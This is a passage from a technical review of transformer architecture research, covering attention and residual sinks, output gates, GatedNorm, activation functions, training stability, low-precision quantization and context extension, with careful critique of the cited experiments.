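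Learned scales could shrink the other dimensions just as well as a residual sink of the same size on every token, but the sink also changes how tokens compare with each other. Suppose a second token has entries of 2 instead of 1. Without a sink, RMSNorm gives both tokens entries of 1, so the difference in size disappears. If both have a sink of 100, their other entries become 0.41 and 0.67. A residual sink could therefore preserve information about size that RMSNorm would otherwise remove. This follows from the formula, but Qiu, Huang and colleagues did not test it.

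### A learned scale before RMSNorm, or a gate after it

If the purpose of residual sinks is rescaling, a model should need them less when it can rescale another way. Qiu, Huang and colleagues tested two other ways of rescaling in the model that already had an output gate.

PreAffine multiplies each dimension by a learned factor before RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{PreAffineRMSNorm}(x) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\lambda_1 \odot x)$$

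Unlike RMSNorm's usual scale, which is applied after the division, this factor can affect the other dimensions. With a factor of 7.19, the highest observed, an entry of 14 has the same effect on the rest of the vector as an entry of 100 would without the factor. The residual stream can then carry smaller values, but the large ones reappear inside the normalization step. The dimension with that factor had a usual scale of only 0.06, so the model still suppressed it after the division.

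GatedNorm instead puts a small gate after each RMSNorm. With $y = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$, it computes

$$y' = \sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{up}}\,\mathrm{swish}(W_{\mathrm{down}}\,y)\big) \odot y$$

where $\mathrm{swish}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$. The first matrix reduces the vector to 16 numbers and the second expands it again, which keeps the gate cheap. To shrink every entry to 0.41, the gate only has to output 0.41 in each dimension, which takes an input of about −0.36 to the sigmoid. No entry has to grow to 100.

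PreAffine lowered the peak from 2,800 to 640 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.954, while GatedNorm lowered them to 430 and 1.951. The learned scales also support the rescaling account. With GatedNorm, the scale furthest from 1 was 0.73, so the model no longer had to suppress any dimension after normalization. In the larger model, PreAffine reduced the peak from 1,960 to 988, and GatedNorm again suppressed the residual sink. Activations stayed low throughout with GatedNorm, but with PreAffine they surged during the first tenth of training and then fell.

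The strongest support for the account comes from a simpler version of GatedNorm with one gate value per token. This gate can only rescale the whole vector, yet it reduced residual sinks about as much as the full version. The model's loss was close to that of the model without GatedNorm, so the improvement in quality seems to require a separate gate value for each dimension. Replacing the gate's sigmoid with tanh, SiLU or no function made large values unstable in the full version and caused training to diverge in the version with one value per token.

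GatedNorm adds 3.7 million parameters to the 2-billion-parameter model, which is about 0.2% of the total, though the paper gives the figure as about 2%. In a test with eight layers, it increased training time by 8.1% with 2,048 dimensions and by 3.6% with 8,192. Qiu, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain why training needs this rescaling. Clipping large values without a substitute raised the loss or made training diverge, which suggests that the values are useful but doesn't show what they do.

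### Changing the feed-forward activation

The feed-forward block is where most large values originate, so its activation function also affects the peak. Modern models mostly use SwiGLU, the design described in the first section, with swish as its nonlinear function. The older GLU uses a sigmoid instead:

$$\mathrm{SwiGLU}(x) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big((W_{\mathrm{up}}x)\odot \mathrm{swish}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}x)\big)$$

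$$\mathrm{GLU}(x) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big((W_{\mathrm{up}}x)\odot \sigma(W_{\mathrm{gate}}x)\big)$$

If both projections give 30, SwiGLU multiplies 30 by about 30 and outputs about 900, while GLU multiplies 30 by about 1 and outputs about 30. GLU therefore lacks the quadratic growth that produces sudden massive activations, although its output is also unbounded.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues compared the two functions in the 2-billion-parameter model, with and without the other changes:

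| Other changes | SwiGLU, peak | SwiGLU, loss | GLU, peak | GLU, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 | 1,300 | 1.975 |
| Output gate | 2,800 | 1.957 | 800 | 1.955 |
| Output gate and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 | 150 | 1.952 |
| Output gate and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 | 280 | 1.948 |

GLU always had a lower peak than SwiGLU. Its loss was 0.011 higher without gates, but slightly lower with an output gate. Qiu, Huang and colleagues conclude that SwiGLU normally performs better because it produces large values more easily, and that this advantage disappears once gates do the rescaling. With gates, GLU's loss was only 0.002 to 0.003 lower, and each design was run only once, so the safer conclusion is that the two perform about equally.

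A feed-forward block can also produce a high peak without multiplying two projections. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested a simpler block, which has two matrices with a smooth nonlinear function called GELU between them. Its peak was 3,369, close to SwiGLU's 3,818, and perplexity was 10.1 with both. But 69.3% of heads had a sink, compared with 46.0% for SwiGLU. Their two designs with much lower peaks also had higher sink ratios than SwiGLU, and their perplexity was worse. The sink ratio was 58.9% and perplexity was 12.5 with a single linear map in each feed-forward block, compared with 73.9% and 10.8 with attention blocks only.

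## Effects on model quality

Most of the changes described so far have little effect on how well a model predicts text. Key and value biases left the loss of small models unchanged, and Dynamic Tanh matched RMSNorm in some studies but not in others. Output gates look more promising, but their gains vary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues found that a gate lowered perplexity by 4.4% in their largest model, but by less than 1% in a smaller model that trained for much longer. Other groups have mostly found small gains or none.

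### What a fair comparison needs

Transformer modifications that improve performance in one codebase often don't in another. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested many proposed modifications in the same setup and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of the ones that helped were minor changes or had been developed in the codebase used for the tests.

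A gate adds parameters, and larger models usually predict better even without a gate. To isolate the gate's effect, researchers need to add as many parameters to the standard model or narrow the gated model's feed-forward blocks. They also need to tune the learning rate separately for each design. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues raised the learning rate of their standard 7-billion-parameter model from 0.0003 to 0.0006, perplexity fell from 10.1 to 10.0, as much as it fell with an elementwise gate. Training also has to be long enough to show whether an early advantage lasts.

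Several seeds are necessary because two runs of the same design end at different losses. (A loss difference of 0.01 corresponds to about 1% in perplexity.) Estimates of this noise vary widely. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only 0.0003 in final loss across three runs of a 700-million-parameter model on the same data in the same order. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained a standard 1.2-billion-parameter model on two kinds of hardware, and the losses differed by 0.015. That may overstate the noise, since they list different numbers of attention heads for the two runs. In Wang's largest models, a sink logit lowered the loss by 0.0013, 0.0026 and 0.0271 with three seeds. A single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence for a difference below about 0.02.

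### The 15-billion-parameter comparison

Qiu, Wang and colleagues trained each design on 400 billion tokens and averaged perplexity over test texts that included English, Chinese, code and mathematics. They also enlarged the standard model in three ways to check whether extra parameters alone would help as much as adding a gate. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8k contains school mathematics problems.

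| Design | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 6.026 | 58.79% | 52.92% |
| 8 key-value heads instead of 4 | 50 million | 5.979 | 59.78% | 52.16% |
| 48 query heads instead of 32 | 201 million | 5.953 | 58.45% | 53.30% |
| Four more experts | 400 million | 5.964 | 58.84% | 52.54% |
| Elementwise output gate | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.82% | 55.27% |
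| Per-head output gate | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.05% | 54.44% |

The model with the elementwise gate had 3.2% lower perplexity than the model with 48 query heads, which adds the same number of parameters. The per-head gate is even stronger evidence that the extra parameters don't explain the improvement, because it achieved almost nine tenths of the elementwise gate's improvement with less than a hundredth of the added parameters.

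All of these models used a peak learning rate of 0.002. If that was too high for the standard model, part of the 0.045 gap in loss would come from the gate's tolerance of higher learning rates. The gap is well above the usual variation between runs, though each design ran only once.

The benchmark scores are less certain. GSM8k has 1,319 test problems, so the elementwise gate's gain of 2.35 points is 31 more correct answers. The model with this gate scores higher than all three enlarged models, by at least 1.0 point on MMLU and 2.0 on GSM8k. But Qiu, Wang and colleagues give two GSM8k scores for their value gate, 53.97% in one table and 51.33% in another, with identical perplexity and MMLU scores. Differences of one or two points on GSM8k are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

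### Smaller models and longer training

The same researchers also compared standard and elementwise-gated models of equal size, with 1.7 billion parameters each.

| Layers | Training tokens | Standard perplexity | Gated perplexity | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 400 billion | 7.499 | 7.404 | 0.013 |
| 28 | 3.5 trillion | 6.180 | 6.130 | 0.008 |
| 48 | 400 billion | 7.421 | 7.288 | 0.018 |
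| 48 | 1 trillion | 7.363 | 7.101 | 0.036 |

In the 28-layer model, the gain from gating shrank from 1.3% to 0.8% when training was almost nine times as long. The gated model still scored higher on all six benchmarks after 3.5 trillion tokens, including MMLU (59.61% against 59.10%) and GSM8k (70.20% against 69.07%). The biggest difference was on the coding test HumanEval, where the gated model solved six more of the 164 problems (37.80% against 34.15%).

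The 48-layer model shows the opposite trend, with a larger gain after 1 trillion tokens than after 400 billion. However, the longer run used a batch four times as large and a higher learning rate, which were chosen to strain training stability. The standard model improved only from 7.421 to 7.363 with the extra data. The gate may have helped mostly by making training work under these settings.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that gating had almost no effect on quality in their 7-billion-parameter models, trained on 100 billion tokens. Perplexity was 10.1 in the standard model, 10.0 with an elementwise gate, 10.1 with a per-head gate and 10.2 with one gate value per token. These figures are rounded to one decimal place, so the elementwise gate could have lowered perplexity by anything from almost zero to 2%. That range is compatible with the results for the 28-layer model but not with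 a gain of 4.4%.

### Whether losing the sink improves the model

The gates that improved quality most in the 15-billion-parameter model also removed the sink, which suggests that the sink was doing harm. But other gates improved quality while leaving much of the sink in place:

| Gate | Perplexity | Share of the elementwise gate's gain | First-token attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | – | 0.467 |
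| Elementwise | 5.761 | 100% | 0.048 |
| Per-head | 5.792 | 88% | 0.073 |
| Head-shared | 5.801 | 85% | 0.301 |
| On values | 5.820 | 78% | 0.297 |
| Limited to 0.5–1 | 5.900 | 48% | 0.451 |
| Same for every input | 5.917 | 41% | 0.364 |

The per-head and head-shared gates differ by only 0.009 in perplexity, although first-token attention is four times as high with the head-shared gate. The value gate and the head-shared gate weakened the sink somewhat, which could explain part of their gains. That explanation is less likely for the gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1, which hardly changed first-token attention but still achieved about half of the full gain.

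Other experiments also show that quality and sinks can vary independently. In the 7-billion-parameter study, a gate computed from the token embedding left far more sinks than the elementwise gate, but both reached a perplexity of 10.0. Computing the training loss only on later positions removed most of the sinks but left perplexity at 10.1. Among standard models, those with better training settings mostly had more sinks, so Sun, Canziani and colleagues treat the sink ratio as a rough sign that optimization is going well.

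Wang also found, at 124 million parameters, that the loss could be lowered without reducing attention to the first token. A value gate lowered the loss by 0.0091, although the first token still received 7.1% of the attention, compared with 6.0% in the standard model. A sink logit cut first-token attention to 0.5% but lowered the loss by only 0.0052. With three seeds, the difference between the two loss reductions is not much larger than its uncertainty.

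The best evidence that sinks do harm comes from models with unusually small starting weights. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao et al., 2026) drew the starting weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $d^{-\gamma}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs to the matrix. For 2,048 inputs, the usual $\gamma = 0.5$ gives a standard deviation of 0.022, while $\gamma = 1$ gives 0.0005. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, the smaller weights raised average attention to the first token by about 0.11. Adding an output gate to these models lowered the loss by about 0.047, compared with 0.004 at the usual scale.

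Hang and colleagues conclude that the stronger sink limited the benefit of small starting weights. The gate did help more where the sink was stronger, but it also changes the model in other ways. Adding a value gate, which leaves much of the sink in place, would help separate the effect of removing the sink from the gate's other effects.

### The non-linearity argument

Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to a limitation of attention that has nothing to do with sinks. Let $x_j$ be the normalized hidden state of token $j$, $W_V$ a head's value matrix, and $W_O$ the part of the output matrix that belongs to this head. The head then adds

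$$\Big(\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,x_jW_V\Big)W_O=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,x_j\,(W_VW_O)$$

to the residual stream. Nothing nonlinear happens between the two matrices, so they act as a single matrix. In LLaMA2-7B, this matrix maps 4,096 dimensions to 4,096 but has a rank of at most 128, because everything passes through a value vector with 128 entries. Many newer models restrict it further by letting several heads share one value matrix. A nonlinear step between $W_V$ and $W_O$ would let the head compute functions that no single matrix can.

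If this argument is right, a gate placed after $W_O$ should not help, and it hardly did, with a perplexity of 6.017. Other nonlinear functions between the matrices should help. Applying RMSNorm to each head's output lowered perplexity to 5.847, which is about two thirds of the elementwise gate's gain, and added almost no parameters.

RMSNorm cannot have helped by giving heads a better way to output nothing, because it undoes any shrinking of their output. In the earlier example with three irrelevant tokens, it turns the noise of (0.33, 1.00) into (0.45, 1.34), and it would give the same result even if a sink had first made the noise fifty times smaller. Qiu, Wang and colleagues don't report first-token attention for this model, so it is unclear whether the model kept its sink.

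Non-linearity is probably only part of the explanation, because some of their other results fit it less well. Applying the nonlinear SiLU to the head outputs, which adds no parameters, lowered perplexity only to 5.975, a fifth of the full gain. Adding a linear term, $Y + XW$, lowered it to 5.882, more than half of the gain. For given attention weights, this term only adds another linear path from the current token's hidden state to the residual stream. Its extra parameters don't fully explain the effect either, since using 48 query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. The gate that is the same for every input is also linear, and it improved perplexity too.

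In *GatedV*, Yu and Zhou (2026) tested the idea more directly by replacing each value $v$ with $\mathrm{SiLU}(v) = v\,\sigma(v)$, which adds no parameters. In a model with 2.3 million parameters, mean perplexity fell from 59.1 to 57.9 over five seeds. In a model with 26 million parameters, with the learning rate tuned separately for each design, it fell from 20.2 to 19.7 over three seeds. The change lowered perplexity for every seed at both sizes. The comparison is careful, but the models are tiny and have a context of only 256 tokens.

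Their control experiments suggest that the nonlinear function alone doesn't explain the gains. In the smaller model, SiLU lowered perplexity by 3.1% at one learning rate and 2.4% at another. When they rescaled and shifted its output so that the values started training with their original mean and variance, the gains fell to 0.35% and 0.63%. The output matrix can learn to undo a fixed rescaling, and because the attention weights sum to 1, the shift only adds a constant vector to the head's output. The rescaled model can therefore compute almost the same functions as the model with unmodified SiLU, so much of the original gain may come from how SiLU changes the start of training.

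*A Statistical Theory of Gated Attention* (2026) reports smaller gains from tanh, another function that adds no parameters. After about 4.6 billion training tokens, perplexity averaged over two seeds was 6.790 in the standard model, 6.771 with tanh on the head outputs and 6.759 with tanh on the values.

### Independent replications

*Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) gives the clearest independent confirmation that output gates help. It adds a gate to five kinds of attention and narrows the feed-forward blocks to keep the parameter count constant. Perplexity fell in all five, including a 0.6% drop from 13.727 to 13.642 for multi-head latent attention, which compresses keys and values to save memory.

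The main negative result comes from Zhao and colleagues, who compared 20 designs with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each on 23 billion tokens with identical settings and measured mean accuracy on 12 benchmarks. They also trained some of the designs with 3 billion parameters:

| Design | 1.2 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.29% | 49.89% |
| Query and key normalization | 48.82% | 51.29% |
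| The same, with a per-head output gate | 48.55% | not tested |
| Sandwich normalization | 48.80% | 50.88% |
| Softmax minus a fixed offset | 49.22% | 50.84% |
| Sigmoid attention | 32.17% | 31.87% |

The gated model scored 0.26 points above the standard model but 0.27 points below the model with only query and key normalization. Both differences are within the noise, because the standard model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.21 points across three seeds and the gated model ran only once. Zhao and colleagues consider gains below about 0.5 points to be normal variation. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate raised the average of the five benchmarks other than HumanEval by 0.7 points, a gain that the smaller test here could easily miss. The smaller test also used short training and one untuned learning rate for all designs. Its result makes a large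 benefit unlikely in this setup but doesn't rule out a small one.

The same study calls its best design at 1.2 billion parameters Softpick, but the formula it gives, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{softmax}(s) - 1/n)$, where $n$ is the number of keys, differs from Zuhri and colleagues' Softpick. It is essentially the fixed-offset version of Elastic-Softmax, which raised the loss in Fu and colleagues' experiments. The good benchmark result therefore doesn't contradict the loss penalty that Zuhri and colleagues found for their Softpick at 1.8 billion parameters.

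The very low score for sigmoid attention also depends on the implementation. Zhao and colleagues divided every sigmoid weight by the text length of 1,024, so no token could receive a weight above about 0.001. A head that focuses on one token then outputs at most about a thousandth of that token's value vector, and later weights would have to grow to compensate. The negative bias described earlier doesn't impose this limit. The validation loss of Zhao and colleagues' sigmoid model was only 2.4% higher than the standard model's, but its accuracy was 16 points lower, so comparisons of attention designs need benchmarks as well as loss.

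## Effects on training stability and low-precision arithmetic

An architectural change that doesn't improve predictions can still be worth making if it lets the model train at a higher learning rate or run at lower numerical precision. There is good evidence that some of the changes bring these benefits, but it is less clear that they do so by removing massive activations.

### How one large value harms the others

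Quantization replaces each number with a small integer and a scale that many numbers share. Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, a paper on preventing large activations, use the simplest scheme, in which the largest value sets the scale. With $b$ bits, a number $x$ from a set $X$ becomes

$$x_q = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{\max|X|}\,(2^{b-1}-1)\right)$$

With 4 bits, the integers run from −7 to 7. Suppose the largest value is 1,000 and ordinary values are near 1. Neighbouring integers then stand for values 143 apart, so every number smaller than about 71 rounds to zero, including all the ordinary ones. If the largest value were 3, the spacing would be 0.43, and a value of 1 would round to 0.86.

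The damage depends on how many numbers share a scale. When Liang and colleagues converted the activations of a 350-million-parameter GPT-2 to 8 bits, perplexity rose from 16.8 to 1,451 with one scale for all tokens, but only to 19.8 with one scale per token. Massive activations occur on only a few tokens, so separate scales keep them from affecting the rest. Per-token scales help less with residual sinks, which are large on nearly every token. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, gives each block of 16 numbers its own scale, so a large value can reduce the precision of at most 15 others.

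Most models are trained in BF16, a 16-bit format in which every number has its own exponent. Storing a large value therefore doesn't reduce the precision of the others, but a small number added to it can be lost to rounding. BF16 keeps only 7 fraction bits, so the values it can represent near 2,622 are 16 apart. It stores 2,622 as 2,624, and adding 1 still gives 2,624.

### Training at high learning rates

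Qiu, Wang and colleagues saw far fewer loss spikes, or sudden jumps in the training loss, when they added an output gate to a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They then made training harder by using 48 layers instead of 28 and raising the learning rate to 0.008:

| Design | Training tokens | Highest learning rate | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 400 billion | 0.004 | 7.421 | 52.04% |
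| Standard | 400 billion | 0.008 | 9.195 | 44.28% |
| Normalized block outputs | 400 billion | 0.008 | 7.407 | 52.07% |
| Elementwise gate | 400 billion | 0.004 | 7.288 | 52.44% |
| Elementwise gate | 400 billion | 0.008 | 7.325 | 54.47% |
| Standard | 1 trillion | 0.0053 | 7.363 | 54.44% |
| Standard | 1 trillion | 0.008 | diverged | – |
| Elementwise gate | 1 trillion | 0.0053 | 7.101 | 55.70% |
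| Elementwise gate | 1 trillion | 0.008 | 7.078 | 56.47% |

In training on 400 billion tokens, doubling the learning rate raised the standard model's perplexity by 24% and the gated model's by 0.5%. Normalizing the block outputs also made the higher rate usable, but the result was no better than the standard model's at a learning rate of 0.004.

The higher learning rate helped the gated model only a little. Perplexity got slightly worse in the runs on 400 billion tokens and improved by 0.3% in those on 1 trillion. Benchmark scores improved more, with GSM8k rising from 32.4% to 36.6% in the shorter runs and from 36.7% to 39.7% in the longer ones. The gate's clearest benefit here is a wider margin for error in choosing the learning rate. However, each row is a single run, and a run near the highest stable learning rate can diverge by chance.

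### Whether rounding errors cause the instability

Qiu, Wang and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that gating may stabilize training by reducing activations, which leads to smaller numerical errors in BF16. A direct test would train the standard model at a learning rate of 0.008 in 32-bit precision. If rounding errors cause the instability, that run should succeed.

Rounding can also ruin a training run. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, studied a small GPT-2 that trains normally in BF16 for several thousand steps before its loss explodes. They traced the failure to FlashAttention, a widely used program that computes attention in blocks to save memory. The program subtracts the largest score from all the scores before exponentiating them, so the top-scoring token has a weight of exactly 1 before normalization. If several tokens tie for the top score,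 the program adds all their value vectors to the sum unscaled.

In the dimensions that caused trouble, those values were mostly negative, and their sums needed more bits than BF16 keeps. In one example, an exact sum of −4.704 was rounded to −4.719. These rounding errors mostly had the same sign, so they built up over many steps and distorted the query weights. Computing the attention output in 32-bit precision prevented the explosion, as did changing the softmax calculation to keep the provisional weights below 1. Qiu and Yao point out that sinks attract high scores, which makes weights of exactly 1 more likely.

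Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, describe a slower failure. Their 450-million-parameter model trained well for 25 billion tokens with FlashAttention-3. Its gradients then grew a thousandfold, and it finished with a loss 0.2 higher than the same model with 32-bit attention. Almost all the excess gradient came from two of the 24 layers, where queries and keys had become very large and almost every query put nearly all its attention on one key.

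The error comes from a sum that should be zero. For a query with attention weights $p_j$, the gradient at score $j$ is

$$g_j = p_j\Big(a_j - \sum_k p_k a_k\Big)$$

where $a_j$ is the dot product of token $j$'s value vector and the gradient at the head's output. Since the weights sum to 1, the $g_j$ sum to 0. The query's gradient is $c\sum_j g_j k_j$, where $k_j$ is token $j$'s key and $c$ is the constant that scales the scores. Because of the zero sum, adding the same vector to every key leaves this gradient unchanged. Rounding each $g_j$ to BF16 can leave a small sum $\rho$ instead of zero, which adds an error of

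$$c\,\rho\,\bar k, \qquad \bar k = \sum_j p_j k_j$$

When one key takes nearly all the attention, the true gradient is close to zero and $\bar k$ is close to that key. If the key is large, even a tiny $\rho$ can produce an error larger than the true gradient. Chen and colleagues give an example in which four keys all have the value 65,536 in one coordinate, $c$ is 1/8 and $\rho$ is −3/1,024. The query's gradient in that coordinate should be 0 but comes out as −24.

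Restoring the zero sum after rounding and fixing a separate rounding error in the forward pass let the model reach the same loss as with 32-bit attention. The two fixes added 4.7% to the time per step. The model also never developed the extreme scores, so the rounding errors partly caused the concentrated attention in the failed run, even though they also depended on it.

Both failures began in attention heads that concentrated on very few tokens. Rounding is therefore a plausible cause of instability in the stress tests too, but sinks may matter more than massive activations. Qiu and Yao suggest that output gates help by stopping the errors from lining up in one direction, but they did not test this on a gated model or on any model larger than GPT-2 Medium.

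### What clipping experiments show

Qiu, Wang and colleagues tested whether large values in the residual stream cause the instability by limiting each entry of a block's output to between −300 and 300, or between −100 and 100, at a learning rate of 0.008. Training still failed to converge properly, and they conclude that large activations in the residual stream are not the only cause. The limits were loose, however. Even with the tighter one, the 96 blocks of a 48-layer model could together add 9,600 to one dimension.

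Qiu, Huang and colleagues instead clipped the residual stream itself in their 2-billion-parameter model and compared the final losses:

| Largest value allowed | Loss without gate | Loss with output gate |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.964 | 1.957 |
| 1,000 | 1.970 | 1.958 |
| 100 | diverged | not reported |
| 10 | diverged | 1.960 |

Without a gate, training diverged early with clipping limits of 10 and 100. With a limit of 1,000, it finished, but loss spikes were frequent and the loss was 0.006 higher. With a gate, even a limit of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003.

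The gated model has weak attention sinks, and most of its large values are residual sinks. These values peaked at 2,800 without clipping, yet training still converged when they were clipped at 10. Training therefore seems to be stable without large residual sinks, as long as attention heads have some way to scale down their output. In a standard model, attention sinks do this with the help of massive activations, and clipping interferes with it. Qiu, Huang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and attribute the instability of sigmoid attention to the same lack of rescaling.

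Clipping residual sinks raised the loss by 0.001 or 0.003 in comparisons of single runs. They also conclude from this that residual sinks improve performance, but the differences are too small to establish it. A difference between a run that diverges and one that finishes is much stronger evidence.

### Running models with 4-bit numbers

The same researchers converted the weights and activations of a larger model, with about 24 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, to NVFP4 after training. All three versions of the model have an output gate, and two also have PreAffine or GatedNorm, which target residual sinks. SmoothQuant shifts large values from the activations into the weights before the conversion. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

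| Version | 16-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit with SmoothQuant | Drop with SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate only | 52.71 | 50.89 | 51.23 | 1.48 |
| Gate and PreAffine | 52.99 | 49.84 | 50.23 | 2.76 |
| Gate and GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.43 | 53.56 | 1.23 |

GatedNorm gave the best 4-bit model, mainly because it was already 2.1 points ahead at 16 bits. Its average drop from 16 to 4 bits was only 0.25 points smaller than with the gate alone. The difference was larger on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, where scores fell by 3.7 points with GatedNorm and 6.7 with the gate alone.

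PreAffine lost the most, although it had halved the peak in the residual stream. This is consistent with its design, which moves large values into the normalization step. A low peak in the residual stream therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will work well in 4 bits. Every version in the comparison has an output gate, so the comparison can't show how much the gate helps.

Engineers can also spread out large values after training. A rotation called a Hadamard transform can turn a single value of 1,000 among 4,096 dimensions into values of magnitude about 16 in every dimension, and a matching rotation of the weights leaves the model's output unchanged. *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU* (2026) compares this method with a training-time change in a 300-million-parameter model. Without rotation, the standard model had a 4-bit perplexity of 1,727 and the modified one 119. With rotation,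 both had a perplexity of about 25. The result comes from one seed of a small model, but it suggests that an engineer who only needs a 4-bit model may not need to change how the model trains.

### Training with 4-bit and 8-bit numbers

Rotation and SmoothQuant can adapt a finished model to low precision, but training in low precision is harder because large values move and grow as the weights change. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* that large values drift between dimensions early in training and later settle in a few fixed ones. They also compared Qwen models with a linear-attention model, which has no softmax. The linear-attention model had fewer extreme values overall but still had spikes within the small blocks that share a scale.

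Some of the linear model's largest values came from its gates. A gate needed an input of about −120 to forget earlier text completely and a large positive input to keep it. Output gates on softmax attention need a much smaller range of inputs, but any check for large values also has to include gates.

Removing the softmax was not enough for lossless 4-bit training. Dong, Fan and colleagues kept the most sensitive operations in higher precision and corrected the rounding error in the fixed dimensions. In a 1.3-billion-parameter linear-attention model, this reduced the loss gap relative to BF16 from 0.94% to 0.58%.

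Query and key normalization can help with 8-bit training. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the Ling 2.0 models, describes how large values in the layer that computes queries, keys and values grew with depth and caused rounding errors. Normalizing the queries and keys suppressed these large values and reduced the errors in all the model's 8-bit operations.

### Penalizing large values during training

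Liang and colleagues leave the architecture unchanged and add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{mean}\!\left[\left(\frac{|h^{(l)}|}{\tau}\right)^{4}\right]$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ contains the hidden states after layer $l$, the mean covers all tokens and dimensions, $\tau = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. Because of the fourth power, a value of 1 adds 0.012 to the sum inside the mean, a value of 3 adds 1, and a value of 1,000 adds about 12 billion. In a 1,000-token text with 4 million hidden-state values per layer, a single value of 1,000 that persisted through every layer would add about 30 to the loss, compared with an ordinary language-modelling loss of around 3.

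They trained GPT-2 models in BF16 and in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format whose more precise variant can't represent values above 448:

| Model | FP8 perplexity | BF16 perplexity | Peak during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 169.8 | 20.0 | 823 |
| with key and value biases | 24.9 | 19.8 | 163 |
| with a learned factor on each head's output | 23.8 | 19.3 | 135 |
| with penalty | 19.3 | 18.7 | 17 |
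| GPT-2, 1.6 billion parameters | 93.3 | 13.8 | 32,889 |
| with penalty | 12.6 | 12.4 | 19 |

The penalty kept the peak at 20 or below in models with up to 7 billion parameters, and FP8 training was up to 36% faster than BF16. The penalty also simplified quantization after training. With one 8-bit scale per tensor for both weights and activations, perplexity rose from 13.8 to 1,873 in the standard 1.6-billion-parameter model, but only from 12.4 to 13.1 in the penalized one.

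The FP8 setup was deliberately harsh. Each tensor had a single scale, based on the largest values in the previous 16 steps, so a sudden large value could overflow. Projects such as DeepSeek-V3 avoid this by giving small blocks their own scales and keeping sensitive operations in 16 bits, so the standard models' collapse doesn't show that FP8 training requires a penalty. The paper is also inconsistent about the larger standard model's FP8 perplexity, which is 193.2 in the text but 93.28 in the table. Even in BF16, the penalty lowered that model's perplexity by 10%, far more than output gates usually do, so the standard models may have been poorly tuned.

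In Swin-T, a small vision transformer, the penalty reduced the peak activation during training from 1,556 to 22. Key and value biases reduced it to 478, softmax-1 to 811 and an output gate to 976. Accuracy was 81.4% with the penalty, 81.2% for the standard model and 80.7% with the gate. The penalty is a strong alternative for someone who only needs small activations, and it adds no parameters or computation at inference. But it acts on hidden states, not attention, so heads may well keep their sinks, as they do in models with normalized block outputs.

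Liang and colleagues argue that massive activations are a mechanical result of how weight matrices align during training, and that the no-op explanation is therefore wrong. As evidence, they fed random noise to a trained Qwen model and still found activations above 1,000. This shows that the trained weights can produce massive activations without meaningful input, but it doesn't explain why training leads to such weights, which is what the no-op explanation addresses.

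The penalty also makes the clipping experiments harder to interpret. These GPT-2 models have no output gate, yet they trained stably with peaks of at most 20, while the ungated 2-billion-parameter model diverged when clipped at 100. One possible reason is that a clipped entry passes no gradient back, so training doesn't push it to become smaller. The penalty does this from the start, which may allow the model to learn another way to form sinks. The models also differ in architecture and training setup, so a fair test would apply both methods to the same model.

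## Effects on long context

Attention sinks matter for long texts because heads rely on them at every position, as the streaming experiments showed. A model that doesn't need sinks might therefore adapt better to texts longer than those it was trained on. The best evidence for this is one experiment with an output gate.

### Extending a model's context

Most recent models use rotary position encoding. It splits each query and key into pairs of dimensions and rotates pair $m$ of the token at position $p$ by the angle

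$$p\,\theta_m, \qquad \theta_m = b^{-2m/d}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions per head, $m$ runs from 0 to $d/2-1$, and $b$ is a constant called the base. Because the query and the key both rotate, the effect of position on their score depends only on the distance between them. The first pair turns by 57 degrees per token, and the last pairs turn very slowly. In LLaMA2-7B, where $b$ is 10,000 and $d$ is 128, the slowest pair turns by only 27 degrees over 4,096 tokens. Over 32,768 tokens it would turn by 217 degrees, so the model would meet angles that never occurred in training. With a base of one million, the same pair would turn by about 2 degrees.

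In *Muir* (2026), a standard transformer with 1.34 billion parameters, pretrained on texts of about 4,000 tokens, could not reliably retrieve a hidden fact from texts longer than about 8,000 tokens. With a higher base and further training on longer texts, it regained perfect recall up to 32,000 tokens.

To make the context four times as long, YaRN, a method from 2023, slows the slowest-rotating pairs fourfold, leaves the fastest unchanged and slows those in between by intermediate amounts. It also multiplies all attention scores by a constant, about 1.3 for a fourfold extension. Engineers can apply it with or without further training.

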